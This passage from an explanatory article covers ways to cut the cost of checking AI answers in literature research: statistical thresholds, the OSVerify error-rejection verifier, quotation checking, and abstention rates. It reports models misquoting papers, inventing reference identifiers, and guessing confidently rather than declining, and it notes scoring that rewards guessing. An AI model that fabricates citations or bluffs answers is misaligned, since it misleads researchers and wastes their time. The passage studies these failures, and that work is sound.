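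$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/0.05)}{1000 \times 0.1}} \approx 0.30.$$

A limit of 5% would then guarantee only that the system accepts no more than about 35% of the wrong answers. Reducing this term to 0.05 would take about 35,000 wrong answers, far more than one researcher is likely to see. In experiments, the method did better than its guarantee, with error rates settling near the chosen limit of 15%.

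The guarantee also applies only to the average over all answers. A system could stay within its limit overall while accepting most of the wrong answers in one small field.

In a test with Sudoku puzzles, a language model proposed one digit at a time. When every proposal got a resource-intensive check, the system solved 44.2% of the puzzles and used 5.32 of these checks per puzzle. With the two thresholds, it solved 43.1% and used 2.87, or 46% fewer. The reduction was smaller on difficult mathematics problems, where the scores that took fewer resources to produce were less decisive.

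In Sudoku, the more demanding check is always right, but in literature research it can be wrong. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly on their own. Such mistakes would also cause the method to adjust its thresholds incorrectly.

Counting checks can also overstate the time saved. In the earlier example, 90 right answers at 3 minutes each and ten wrong ones at 30 minutes each take 570 minutes in total. If the system accepts 60 of the right answers unchecked, the number of checks falls by 60% but the time falls by only 32%, because a person still has to check all ten wrong answers. Rejecting five of the wrong answers automatically would save almost as much time as accepting the 60 right ones.

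Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) focus on such rejections in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They aim to have software reject as many wrong solutions as possible while limiting the share of right ones it rejects, for instance to 5%. People then review everything that remains.

The program OSVerify checks a solution in two steps. One model looks for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller parts of it. Another model judges each proposed error 16 times, deciding whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The program rejects the solution if enough of these judgements confirm any one error. The idea is that judging a specific error is easier than deciding whether a whole solution is right.

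Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify on mathematics problems, deliberately using two weaker models from 2025. On average, it left 46% fewer wrong solutions for people to review than asking a model 16 times whether the whole solution was right. When the model that judges the errors had additional training, it left 57% fewer. On research-level problems with a 5% limit, OSVerify rejected 58.0% of the wrong solutions, while repeated voting rejected 35.9%. If one solution in ten is right, a reviewer would read about five solutions for each right one with OSVerify and about seven with repeated voting.

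These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers set the rejection threshold using the same solutions they tested. On new problems, the program could reject more than 5% of the right solutions. The researchers also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found errors in all 11, and experts confirmed the errors. The main conclusions still held after corrections.

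The approach seems promising for claims that a text contradicts. "The study was qualitative, so it can't have measured a 27% gain" is a specific objection that a second model or a person can quickly check against the paper. The approach would help less with the multiplication claim, where the only objection may be that nobody has found a supporting study. Judging that objection still takes the same long search.

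### Quotations and pointers

The model that writes the answer can also make it easier to check by quoting the exact sentence behind each claim and giving its page. In experiments, people judged answers faster when they saw only the relevant passages. A simple program can also search the cited paper for the quoted words. If the program has the complete text and can't find the sentence, the quotation is wrong, unless the mismatch comes from a different edition or an error in the scanned text.

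Such a check is worthwhile because models misquote. Wu and colleagues asked chatbots to copy the last sentence of a paper's introduction and two captions, and to count its figures and tables. Between 73% and 91% of the responses had at least one error or omission. The models often copied a sentence from the abstract instead of the introduction, and some captions came from other web pages about the paper. But in a controlled set-up with search tools, 88% to 92% of GPT-5's responses were correct.

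A genuine quotation may still not support the claim, so somebody has to read the surrounding text. The misread correlation of 0.798 in the report on language learners is an example.

It also helps if the answer states what the evidence covers and where the model searched. For the question about bees, a model could report that bees learned to add or subtract one element, that the researchers listed multiplication as a subject for future work, and that searches of two named databases found no later study. The biologist could confirm the first two points from one paper and then try a different database.

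### When should a model decline to answer?

When a model declines to give an answer it can't support, the researcher has nothing to refute. Models differ greatly in how often they guess instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), the firm reported a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

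Suppose two models with these rates can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The first would add about 12 wrong answers and the second about one. If it takes 3 minutes to confirm a right answer and 30 to refute a wrong one, checking would take almost ten hours for the first model and less than four and a half for the second. Either way, the researcher would still have to answer the other 20 questions by hand.

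The firm's test measures how well models recall facts, not how well they research the literature, so the rates could be quite different for a model that searches for papers. A low rate also doesn't mean a model answers many questions correctly, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

Declining too often also makes a model less useful. When Wu and colleagues asked for the details of several papers at once, GPT-5 gave incomplete answers in 66% of cases, although it could find the same papers when asked about them individually. Gemini always returned the full number of references, but when asked about ten papers, 35% of its responses contained invented identifiers that led to different papers. The researchers' failure rate counts both kinds of response equally, even though a false reference is harder for the reader to notice than a missing one. Equal scoring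 gives developers the same incentive to reward guessing that Kalai and colleagues criticised.

The longer a wrong answer takes to refute, the surer a model should be before it answers. If an exact quotation cut this time from 30 minutes to 3, the required chance of being right would fall from 64% to 15%, by the earlier break-even calculation. Many answers that the model should otherwise withhold would then be worth showing.
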